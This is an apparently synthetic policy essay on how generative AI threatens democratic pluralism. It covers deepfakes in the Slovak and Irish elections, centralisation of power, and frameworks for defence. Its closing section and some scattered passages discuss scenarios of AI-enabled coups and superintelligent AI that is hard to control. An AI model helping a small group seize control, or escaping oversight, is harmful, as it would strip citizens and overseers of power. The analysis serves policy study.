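# Strategies for Defending Democratic Pluralism against AI-Driven Fragmentation and Concentration of Power

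## Two dangers to pluralism and three kinds of defence

Pluralism is a social order in which groups with different beliefs and interests keep real power and can live and decide together without one ruling the rest. Liberal democracies depend on it, and artificial intelligence threatens it in two ways. It can cause fragmentation, as cheap forgery, impersonation and personalised content destroy shared facts, trusted identification and private communication within groups. It can also cause centralisation, as the cost of the best AI systems, the labour they replace and the surveillance they make possible gather economic, informational or coercive power in few hands. The proposed defences are of three kinds: withdrawing from exposed digital channels, containing the technology and its owners, and mobilising technology and citizens to strengthen democratic institutions.

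Majority rule alone does not make a society plural. The blogger Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If every new building needs the town's approval, the mosque probably never gets built, since most voters think it would serve a false religion. The vote is fair, but it lets one group decide how another may live. Masley calls this homogenising democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people who disagree about what a good life is all keep some control, and some vetoes, over how the state governs them. The distinction matters for AI because a defence could protect elections without protecting pluralism. If a government stopped forged videos by licensing every speaker, majority voting would remain intact, but every minority would depend on whoever issued the licences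 for permission to speak.

### What self-government needs

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, and Glen Weyl, a research lead at Microsoft, call the two dangers "the twin threats of collapse and singularity" in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (2024). They use "collapse" to mean fragmentation and "singularity" to mean centralisation. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had popularised "singularity" as a name for the point at which technological change outruns human control. Allen and Weyl extend it to any future in which a single will directs social life, whether that will belongs to a class of engineers, a few firms, a despotic state or a machine.

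They argue that the usual list of democratic rights leaves out the information infrastructure those rights depend on. A right to speak is worth little if noise drowns out every speaker, as is a right to vote if someone can cheaply counterfeit voters and their papers. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound and video on request) strains this infrastructure in several places.

Identification is the most basic of them. An honest election needs a list of who may vote and a way to check that each ballot comes from someone on it. People prove who they are by what they are (a fingerprint), what they know (a secret) or what they hold (a card or a key). Allen and Weyl think AI poses little threat to fingerprints taken in person or physical keys that nobody can copy, but a serious one to voice identification and documents that software can reproduce. AI also makes secrets, the natural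 fallback, easier to guess. Allen and Weyl wonder what happens once every fraudster can afford a Sherlock Holmes, who could easily work out the name of your primary school. Their worst case is the American Social Security number. Officials issue it after very light checks and people share it so routinely that it is hardly secret, yet it is still the standard proof of identity across American life.

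By autumn 2026, impersonation had spread to ordinary election campaigns. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reported an FBI warning about fraudsters who imitate candidates to take supporters' money and personal details.

The threat to private association gets less attention than forged videos, but it may matter as much. A union, a church or an opposition party needs to work out its aims and plans before its opponents hear of them. Encryption and law protect some of this privacy, but according to Allen and Weyl, it has been protected mainly by the scarcity of people who are good at snooping. A skilled intelligence analyst or an expert reader of body language could uncover most of what people think of as private. Few people can afford to hire one, but cheap AI makes the same abilities widely available.

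Self-government also needs some shared knowledge, so that citizens who disagree are at least arguing about the same events. Allen and Weyl cite Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which diverting digital content makes joint action impossible for the lower classes, while the ruling elite can coordinate because they all read the same printed newspaper. Software that tailors content to each reader pushes everyone towards the position of the novel's lower classes.

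Recent elections provide some evidence of this strain. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a policy institute, ran on popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. Ahmed also reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Readers who turned to those outlets to verify a story could therefore have found the same fabrication there.

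Deepfakes can lead voters both to believe fake footage and to doubt real footage. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported on an advertisement by Ken Paxton, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, in which a synthetic version of his opponent James Talarico delivers Talarico's own past remarks, some of them reworded or taken out of context. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Walker that the bigger worry is bad actors dismissing real footage as fake. Legal scholars call the advantage this gives dishonest people the liar's dividend. It grows with public awareness of deepfakes, so teaching voters to be suspicious is at best a partial remedy.

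These strains have a common root in the loss of what Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) call "contextual confidence" in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*. They define the context of a message as its "who, why, where, when, and how", as distinct from its content, the "what". People have contextual confidence when they can identify the authentic context of a communication and protect the communication from reuse and recombination outside the context they intended. Two friends talking in a kitchen have plenty of it. They know who is there, and if one later repeats the other's words, listeners allow for errors of memory. People have less of it with email, because the sender may be an impostor and anyone can forward the exact text.

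The idea ties authenticity to privacy. A group needs to know who is taking part before it can set rules about what they share outside, but verifying identities gains it little if it cannot stop its conversations from leaking. The idea also judges communication by whether it is truthful, while many discussions of misinformation ask whether it is true. An honest news report that later proves wrong does not violate this norm, but a thousand accurate letters to a legislator from invented constituents do, because they hide who is speaking and why. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which American state legislators could not tell AI-written emails from human ones. The truthfulness standard is convenient for a plural society because nobody has to appoint a judge of what is true.

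### How AI gathers power

The most visible source of centralisation is the price of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Describing the situation as of 2023, Allen and Weyl put the cost of a single training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 100 million dollars or more. They compared the company with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs on a similar budget after adjusting for inflation. The Manhattan Project employed more than a thousand times as many people, had one narrow purpose, and came to an end. OpenAI had a few hundred staff and a mission to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Headcount is a crude measure of power, and the company has grown since, but the comparison shows how few people were making the choices. Those choices also took effect unusually directly, because a developer's decision about how a model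 behaves reaches users with almost no intermediaries, whereas even a dictator has to work through layers of officials.

Power could also concentrate more slowly, without anyone plotting a coup, if the economy comes to need less human labour. Allen and Weyl note that labour's share of national income in most advanced economies has fallen by about 10 per cent since its peak in the 1970s, which economists usually attribute to machines that replace workers and to the growing market power of large firms. Nearly all of that fall came before generative AI, so it is evidence of a trend that AI could accelerate, not of AI's effects so far. Masley argues that ordinary people have leverage over the powerful partly because they add economic value and can withdraw their cooperation when someone threatens their political rights. If machines do the work, the powerful have less reason to care what voters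 want. On this view, democracy may be a lucky product of the industrial economy and could disappear with it, though this is speculation, as Masley more or less admits.

Surveillance is the remaining source of concentrated power. Allen told Gultasli, in *Prof. Allen*, that power concentrates through control of data and of the capacity to watch people, as well as through capital. Cheap surveillance therefore contributes to both dangers, because it breaks up private association and strengthens whoever conducts it.

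Remedies for one danger can nonetheless worsen the other. Putting AI under one central authority might reduce forgery but would concentrate power, while releasing every model freely would spread power but multiply forgery. Allen and Weyl add that an autocrat has an easier job than a plural society, because the autocrat has to fear only disorder, while a plural society has to avoid both disorder and domination.

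### Three families of defence

Allen and Weyl sort the possible responses under three headings: retreat, containment and mobilisation. Each has an aim of its own.

Withdrawal, or "retreat", leaves AI itself unchanged and is meant to make democracy depend less on channels that AI can corrupt. People settle what is true by meeting in person, asking those they know, or using paper.

Containment aims to limit what AI, its outputs and its owners can do. It includes detecting, marking and restricting synthetic content, and regulating the companies that produce it. Allen and Weyl think such measures work against bad actors only if much of the world coordinates.

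Supporters of mobilisation want to strengthen institutions by using AI, cryptography and public participation to help a democracy identify, inform and hear its citizens better. Allen and Weyl favour this approach because they think neither of the other two can protect a plural society alone and each has drawbacks. Weyl's employer builds and sells AI, which is a possible conflict of interest when he recommends more technology, though it does not make the argument wrong.

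The families cross with the dangers as follows.

| | Withdrawal | Containment | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Meetings in person to check what is true | Watermarks on AI output | Community Notes on disputed posts |
| Centralisation | Leaving a dominant company's platform | Competition rules for AI companies | Public deliberation on the rules an AI model follows |

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in AI output that software can later detect. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches a user-written note to a post when people who usually disagree rate the note helpful. Allen and Weyl supply five of the six entries or something close to them. They name no tool for withdrawal from concentrated power, so the sixth entry, leaving the platform, is the nearest fit to their definition. That entry is thin because concentrated power is hard to withdraw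 from. A town can hold its debates in a hall without asking anyone's permission, but a citizen who closes an account does not escape a company whose software her bank, her employer and her government all use.

### One forged recording, three responses

Suppose a week before a national election, an audio clip appears in which a candidate seems to tell a journalist how her party will rig the vote. The voice sounds like hers, but she denies everything, and nobody can yet prove whether the clip is real.

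Something similar happened in Slovakia in 2023. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, an extremist outlet released a fake recording a week before the election in which President Zuzana Čaputová seemed to endorse a far-right candidate. Two days before the vote, a clip appeared of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, apparently discussing electoral fraud with a well-known journalist. It spread during the legal "silence period", when Slovak media may not discuss election news. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, and foreign newspapers asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung.

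Under withdrawal, voters ignore the clip because it is a recording sent to their phones by an unknown source. The candidate spends the week in town halls, where people can question her in person, and her party sends canvassers to doors. Nobody has to establish whether the clip is genuine, but this defence does require halls, canvassers and neighbours who trust one another. Allen expects something similar to happen even if nobody chooses it, because as people learn that they cannot tell real material from synthetic, they will rely on those they know, and trusted messages will travel less far.

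Containment means detecting a fake clip, for example by its watermark, labelling it, taking it down, and perhaps prosecuting its maker. Slovakia mostly relied on this. As The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* recounts, state bodies and an outside analyst judged the Šimečka audio fake, TikTok began blocking it in the early afternoon, Meta followed by late evening, and AFP labelled individual posts as false with a link to an explanation. Ireland took the same approach in 2025, when a fake news bulletin announced, days before the presidential election, that candidate Catherine Connolly had pulled out. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reported that people on Facebook and X had seen it tens of thousands of times, and that Meta removed it after the Electoral Commission raised concerns. In RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, Art O'Leary, the commission's head, compared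 the work to "whack-a-mole" because a deleted video can reappear anywhere.

A mobilising response has to begin before the clip appears. The candidate's office signs its genuine recordings cryptographically, so that voters can compare a leak with them. Users from rival camps write and agree on a note on the post, which is more convincing to her opponents' supporters than a company's ruling would be. If the dispute is about how the election is being run, a standing public forum in which the parties already take part can set out what each side accepts. A week may be enough for that, but two days probably isn't when the press is legally required to stay silent.

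The recording also involves the second danger, because someone has to decide whether to contain it. In Slovakia, that decision fell to a handful of foreign companies and two public bodies that were only about a year and a half old. According to The Dial, there was reason to fear that Fico would close those bodies after his win. If the owner of the main platform had supported one side, or if the government had made the clip, containment would have left the decision to a party with a stake in the outcome.

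De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt that the clip decided the election. Fico's distrustful supporters tended to avoid pollsters, so Šimečka's apparent lead may never have existed. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half already believed stories about election manipulation. Politicians themselves shared the clip. The Dial concluded that nobody can definitively gauge its effect. This evidence suggests that a forgery does most harm where people have already lost trust. That favours defences that rebuild trust, and is a reason to doubt that better detection will be enough.

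The Irish election supports the same conclusion. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found AI-made posts both in a "spoil the vote" campaign and among false claims about the candidates. Voters spoiled 213,738 ballots, 12.9 per cent of the turnout. No one knows how many of them did so because of the AI posts, and a protest on that scale presumably had causes that predated the posts.

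### Rival ways of sorting the defences

Researchers disagree about which of the three families some defences belong to. Allen and Weyl classify watermarks as containment and Community Notes as mobilisation. Jain and colleagues assign them the other way round, even though Allen and Weyl cite Jain and colleagues' paper when they introduce the families.

The disagreement arises because each pair of labels draws a different distinction. Jain and colleagues call a measure containment if it is reactive, restoring context that an existing technology has already removed. Community Notes is containment because it counters the habit, formed on the internet, of accepting posts without provenance. They call a measure mobilisation if it is proactive, setting a norm before bad habits form. Watermarking counted as mobilisation in 2023 because the norms for AI-made content were still unsettled. They mention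 withdrawal only briefly, granting that a return to conversation in person would reduce many of the threats before turning to tools for every kind of communication.

Allen and Weyl sort measures by their purpose. A watermark limits the technology by flagging AI output so that people can discount it, whereas Community Notes improves an institution by helping people who disagree find common ground. Digital identity falls into both categories. Allen and Weyl treat Estonia's national system, through which citizens reach public services online, as a model of mobilisation, while Jain and colleagues class government-issued digital identities as containment because these override the internet's custom of anonymity.

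Sorting measures by timing has a practical drawback, because the same measure can change category as the threat it addresses spreads. Jain and colleagues say that the key distinction is whether a measure addresses challenges that already exist or ones that have yet to become widespread. Forged political media were closer to the second kind in 2023 and are plainly the first kind now, so a watermark introduced in 2026 would belong to a different family from an identical one introduced in 2023. The paper's own classification is also not entirely consistent. Its summary table puts data verification (proof of what data a model learned from) under containment and deniable messages (which only the intended recipient can verify) under mobilisation, while its section headings put each in the opposite family.

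Classifying defences by purpose works better, provided one accepts that a tool can serve several purposes. A platform that uses cryptographic signatures to filter out unsigned political videos is containing AI. A city that uses them to let real residents, and only real residents, vote on its budget is mobilising. A clerk who gives up on both uses and asks people to come to the counter with a paper document has withdrawn. Signatures therefore don't belong to a single family, and neither do AI models.

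Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, divide the work differently. In *Rewiring Democracy*, they told Jacobsen about the four-part plan in their 2025 book of the same name: resist inappropriate uses of AI, reform the ecosystem that produces it, use it responsibly in government, and renovate democracy to prepare for it. Resistance covers parts of withdrawal and containment, since people can refuse a harmful use or forbid it. Reform is largely containment of the owners, through data privacy law for instance, but it also includes publicly built AI models that would compete with private ones. Responsible use is mobilisation. Renovation fits the three kinds of defence least well. Schneier called it the most urgent of the four parts and said that most of the changes it needs would not be specific to AI. Allen has since moved in a similar direction. She told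 Gultasli that the United States must first deal with money in politics and restore voting rights, because rules for technology companies are of little use while those companies' allies hold power.

The fourfold plan is the better checklist for a legislator because it shows clearly what to ban, fund or repair. It is weaker as an account of the dangers, since Schneier and Sanders organise their case around the concentration of power and give fragmentation no separate place in the four parts. They do explain clearly why the technology alone does not determine which family it belongs to. Sanders calls AI "a power magnifying technology" and contrasts two uses of it. In Massachusetts, colleagues of his are trying out AI that helps groups of people agree on policy proposals. Dubai's ruler has pledged to use AI to draw up a plan for the federal and local laws of the United Arab Emirates, and to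 revise it more often than ordinary lawmaking allows. Sanders observes that he will not be able to do that with the next version of ChatGPT, however good it is.

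## Theoretical arguments: what each defence costs

Allen and Weyl claim that the remedies for one danger can worsen the other. Their argument is modelled on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why liberty is rare.

### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to control the state. In an interview with Prospect, Robinson described a state that dominates society, as in China, as a "despotic leviathan", and said the leviathan is absent where society dominates the state, as in Yemen or Lebanon. Liberal democracy needs the "shackled leviathan" in between, and the narrow corridor is the range in which it can last.

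The absence of a state does not make people free. Stateless societies can avoid widespread violence, but only through restrictive customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms", according to an MIT News article on their book. A state can free people from these customs, but society must then keep the state itself from stifling freedom.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) plots the corridor on a plane, with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's on the vertical. The corridor runs up the diagonal. It is narrowest at the bottom, where both powers are weak, and widens towards the top, because liberty is easier to sustain once both are strong. Countries have to keep moving to stay inside it. According to a review in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, new problems lead people to demand more of the state. Society's control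 over the state must then grow as well. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

Applied to AI, the corridor model suggests judging a defence by whether it strengthens state and society together. An office that licenses AI models strengthens the state, and unless citizens also gain more control over that office, the country drifts towards despotism. Releasing every model to everyone strengthens private groups, including criminal ones, and pushes the country towards lawlessness. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect pressure in both directions from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. Governments could use it for surveillance on a new scale, while armed, rich or clever private groups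 could use it to escape government control. They look for these effects in the decisions of individual officials, in the structure of agencies, and in elections and other channels of public feedback. For instance, if software makes the decisions now left to ten thousand caseworkers, one instruction from the top can change all of those decisions at once, without any caseworker there to object.

Songhori tried to measure the corridor by having four language models score the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade, on scales from 0 to 10. The scores for society's power closely followed V-Dem, an index built from expert judgements, in China (a rank correlation of 0.89) and France (0.87). For decade-to-decade changes in state power, the correlation was roughly zero in most countries, partly because the V-Dem measure covers only control of territory and hardly changes in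 settled states. V-Dem was also almost certainly in the models' training data, so even close agreement is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The corridor is therefore more useful for raising questions than for measurement. Still, one pattern in the scores is relevant to proposals to mobilise citizens. In China after 1949 and Iran after 1979, revolution briefly raised society's power, and the new state then demobilised the people who had carried it out.

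### Why leaving or restricting may not be enough

Allen and Weyl object to withdrawal because, if democracies retreat from digital life, authoritarian governments will go on developing it and using it to tighten their control. *Plurality*, a 2024 book by Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, offers some evidence that this has begun. In the United Nations' 2022 index of digital government, the United Arab Emirates ranked 13th and Saudi Arabia 31st, ahead of Canada, Italy, Brazil and Mexico. The founders of OpenAI have also said that they sought government funding before turning to private investors, and were refused.

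Papers disagree about what autocracies gain from this. Cheap surveillance is the obvious gain, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that an international market spreads the systems to countries with no authoritarian history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a ruler can never be sure of human supporters, whereas AI might let a regime store its values and copy them indefinitely. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) instead expects governments that rely on autonomous AI agents to become less secure in the long run, because the agents feel no loyalty or fear and a police state cannot threaten them into compliance. Who is right depends on whether rulers will be able to make AI systems reliably hold the values they are given. If they can, AI entrenches their rule. Otherwise they will have the same trouble controlling AI as everyone else, though they can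 still use it for surveillance in the meantime.

The objection is much weaker against selective withdrawal. A country can count its votes on paper and still lead the world in chip design. The figures in *Plurality* concern governments that failed to invest, not citizens who prefer to settle some things face to face.

Selective withdrawal does have a drawback, which the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain. Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation's decline, leaving (exit) and staying to press for improvement (voice). Easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman thought Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest could send their goods by truck. Similarly, when a platform fills with forgeries, the users most bothered by them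 leave, and the company hears less from its critics. But being able to leave also strengthens voice. A city that could return to paper ballots tomorrow can bargain harder with its voting software supplier than a city that has scrapped its ballot boxes. So a democracy has reason to keep the means of withdrawal in working order even if it seldom uses them.

The problem with containment is that somebody has to decide who may build and use AI. Allen and Weyl argue that defensive regulation tends to leave development with a few companies that answer to no electorate, and gives a technical advantage to autocracies that do not hold back. Promoting competition and open release instead spreads forgery and also splits up the resources that developers in democracies would need to keep pace with autocratic models. A policy meant to disperse power could therefore lead to disorder at home, domination from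 abroad, or both.

Democracies have sometimes got through emergencies, such as world wars and pandemics, by temporarily concentrating power. Allen and Weyl think this approach is badly suited to AI because AI changes very fast and affects nearly everything. Nobody can say how long the danger will last, either, so an emergency power would be close to permanent.

### A toy model of the trade-off

A small formula makes the structure of this argument easier to see. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let g be the strictness of gatekeeping, from 0 (anyone may build, copy and use any model) to 1 (one authority decides everything). Let a be the chance that fragmentation destroys democracy when there is no gatekeeping, and b the chance that centralisation destroys it when gatekeeping is total. As g rises, the risk of fragmentation falls in proportion and the risk of centralisation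 grows. If the two risks are independent, democracy survives with probability

(1 − a(1 − g))(1 − bg)

With a and b both at 0.4, the probability of survival is 0.60 at either extreme of g. At g = 0.5 each risk is 0.2, so survival is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and compromise adds only four percentage points. If mobilisation cuts a and b to 0.2, survival at g = 0.5 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and even the extremes reach 0.80. Reducing the dangers raises survival far more here than finding the ideal strictness does, which illustrates Allen and Weyl's case for mobilisation.

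| Assumed risks | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, b = 0.4 (starting point) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.2 (mobilisation lowers both risks) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.6 (mobilisation lowers one, raises the other) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.4 (unrestricted AI is extremely dangerous) | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The conclusion rests entirely on the assumption that mobilisation lowers both risks. Suppose a government introduces a digital identity that defeats impersonators but also lets officials follow everyone who uses it. Then a might fall to 0.2 while b rises to 0.6, and at g = 0.5 survival is 0.63, slightly worse than with no scheme at all. (The break-even value of b is about 0.58.)

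By the formula, the best response to such a scheme would be to abolish gatekeeping, for a survival rate of 0.80, but only because the model assumes that power concentrates solely through gatekeeping. In reality, the cost of training and the replacement of labour can concentrate power without it. The assumption that the two risks are independent is also doubtful, since, as *Plurality* notes, authoritarian governments use the chaos of social media to divide democracies. With a at 0.4, some intermediate strictness beats both extremes only while b lies between about 0.29 and 0.67, so an extreme is best when one danger is much larger than the other.

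AI may also be a smaller part of the problem than the formula implies. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) call synthetic content "more or less irrelevant so far" because democratic institutions face so many other threats. By their figures, 2.3 billion people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion in 2016. If they are right, much of what could lower *a* is unrelated to AI.

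### Resilience or non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, share the worry about gatekeepers but look for the remedy in resilience, the capacity to deal with harm that a society builds before the harm arrives. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) contrasts resilience with non-proliferation, which uses export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI.

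Critics of non-proliferation expect capable models to spread anyway, because many organisations already know how to build them, training costs keep falling and criminals ignore licences. They also expect the policy to make failures worse, because when most applications depend on a few models, a flaw in one model can expose every application that uses it. Worms spread in a similar way in the 2000s, when nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies have the expertise to build models, only their researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs.

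*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers cannot foresee and that this justifies extraordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts before harm is demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They predict that restrictions would escalate because AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, which is hard to get and made nuclear controls workable, and because rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep its controls effective would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to company-hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

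Their historical examples only partly support this prediction. In the 1990s the US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. As first written, a 1995 bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions on the internet, but Congress passed a much narrower version. Ordinary politics scaled back the restriction in both cases. FBI surveillance, which grew after terrorists began using dynamite, is a better example of a power that lasted.

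Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their model for resilience. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defending against biological attack with better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. In the toy model, such measures lower a and leave g unchanged.

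Thompson's worry still holds, because defences take time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops. Society could recover from those attacks but might not recover from an engineered pathogen. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects that without intervention today's frontier risks will eventually come from "open-source models on consumer hardware". Still, the two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. They object to treating those few months as a defence, because the time is useful only for building one.

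Their most damaging admission is that the US federal government is bad at getting legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools and companies to act together, which resilience requires. Restricting a handful of AI companies is easier because the president can do it alone, so a state that lacks the capacity for resilience is likely to use this cruder power instead. They also acknowledge that competition and open releases help against ordinary misuse but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They therefore advise governments to pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course. Being ready to change course helps less with open-weight models than with most policies, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

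### Defensive and decentralised technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people. In 2023 he named this position "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised". A vaccine or an encrypted messaging service makes its users safer without giving anyone power over them. If enough technology were like that, the trade-off would weaken, because society could reduce the danger of chaos without appointing a gatekeeper.

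This programme appeals partly because people can support it without agreeing on how fast AI will advance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as just another tool, yet concludes that their policies may be right for other reasons. The more abnormal AI is, the more dangerous it would be to slow defence while adversaries speed up attack. Similarly, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists technologies for withstanding AI-driven disruption under their own heading, alongside improvements in the government's own understanding and capabilities.

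It is hard to decide which technologies count as defensive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance could expose bioterrorists or coup plotters, but could also help a regime entrench itself. One reasonable test is whether a tool favours the defender when both sides have it. Software that finds security flaws passes, at least where owners patch their systems. Surveillance fails because whether it protects or oppresses people depends on who runs it, and a decentralised defence is supposed to work no matter who does.

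Decentralisation has drawbacks as well. *Plurality* blames blockchains for feeding polarisation and lists speculation, fraud and tax evasion among the uses of digital currencies. Tools that let people do without the state do not improve their control over it, and a country can leave the corridor because its state is too weak as well as because it is too strong. The best answer is that decentralised protection does not require an absent government. For example, a health ministry can pay for vaccine research and air filters in schools without gaining any power over the people these measures protect.

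### Stopping short of the most dangerous systems

Allen and Weyl mostly treat restriction as control over who gets access to AI. A government, or preferably a group of governments, could instead limit how capable anyone's AI becomes. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes this case in *Keep The Future Human*. He fears that AGI would give governments or private interests effective means of mass surveillance and manipulation, and would damage debate and elections until democratic institutions lost their credibility and were replaced. He wants humanity to forgo AGI and build powerful tools for human experts instead. He thinks medicine has plenty of biologists and needs better instruments for them more than it needs a server farm of digital geniuses. Aguirre admits that forgoing AGI would delay some cures, which he calls "a real cost".

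In theory, the proposal avoids the toy model's trade-off. Gatekeeping restricts who may use a dangerous system, whereas a limit that binds everyone, including governments, means that nobody has one, so a and b both fall. Even if such a limit is unattainable, someone who thinks unrestricted AI is very dangerous has grounds for strict gatekeeping. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.4, the probability of survival is 0.10 with no gatekeeping, 0.44 at the halfway point and 0.60 under total control. People who disagree about open-weight models may differ only in their estimates of a.

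Enforcing a worldwide limit would bring back a gatekeeper, because it needs inspectors with access to data centres and somebody with the authority to shut them down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such monitoring becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so keeping it effective would take ever harsher measures. A limit with a military exemption would be worse than none, because it would reserve the strongest systems for the people who already command the most force. Having rival states inspect one another would spread the authority, but this depends on ways of checking compliance that parties who distrust each other can accept, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats these as technology that still needs developing.

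Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of a pause can make the same argument against building AGI, because it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and who can just as reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small. The principle does not settle the matter until someone decides whether building AGI or preventing it needs justifying.

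### What makes a public powerful

Mobilisation can lower the risk of centralisation only if it gives citizens real power, and the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han doubt that much of the current work on AI and democracy would do so. They argue that researchers in this field tend to picture democracy as disinterested individuals, often chosen at random, who reason their way to agreement while software summarises what they think. Farrell and Han see politics as a contest among organised groups with interests. People form their opinions inside parties, churches, unions and movements. They accept defeat because they expect to compete again, and they stay through disagreements out of what Hirschman called loyalty. Farrell and Han follow the philosopher John Dewey in defining a public by a shared problem and by the continuing relationships through which people act on it, so a panel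 that meets for a weekend falls short because its members lack those relationships.

One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, whose history David Robinson tells in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first and then had to make room for patients and donors' families. The compromise took ten years to reach and left some people unhappy, but most could accept it.

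Their other example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, rural white workers and people from 500 child-care centres. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, ending the constitutional right to abortion, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and some of its rural and Black members supported the ruling. The coalition stayed together because its leaders had spent years in regular meetings learning to bargain with one another. In 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation from a state senate with a one-vote majority. Software that grouped members by opinion would have found the split over abortion within minutes without giving them a reason to stay together.

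If Farrell and Han are right, tools that collect opinions could barely change either risk in the toy model. Some uses of AI could even increase fragmentation. For example, a campaign that sends each small group of voters its own tailored appeal may win the election with supporters who have nothing in common. Organisation alone does not guarantee protection against these risks either, since Germany's dense network of associations helped the Nazis to power.

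The criticism applies more to the tools than to Allen and Weyl, who also want citizens to build relationships and trade favours, and hope AI can make this possible among millions. They expect new forms of democracy to develop outside official institutions, perhaps in towns, before gaining formal power. Their precedent is the American Revolution, which Hannah Arendt thought succeeded where the French one failed because the colonists had already practised local self-government. But they concede that the existing tools are immature and assume users act in good faith, and that people in office will defend the arrangements that put them there. The hope that mobilisation will lower both risks therefore depends on tools that nobody has built yet. Publics of the kind Farrell and Han describe also form slowly. If one normally takes ten years to settle a hard question, even convinced supporters of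 mobilisation have a reason to want some containment in the meantime.

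## Scenarios and forecasts: how a few people could take control, and what would stop them

How much containment a democracy needs while its publics are still forming depends on how a small group could take control of it. Several researchers have described possible routes step by step, and one has estimated their probabilities. Nobody has yet taken control by any of these routes, so the evidence consists of proposed mechanisms, fictional scenarios and informed guesses.

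### The power to refuse

Masley's point that people can withdraw their cooperation applies to soldiers and officials as well as workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, observes that even dictators depend on this cooperation, which spreads power through a society. Anyone a ruler needs can refuse, work slowly, talk to a journalist or change sides. They lose that power if AI can do their jobs.

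Large undertakings still require many people's consent. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that it takes 1.5 million people to run Amazon. Whoever leads them has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. In terms of the narrow corridor, much of society's strength comes from doing work the state cannot do without.

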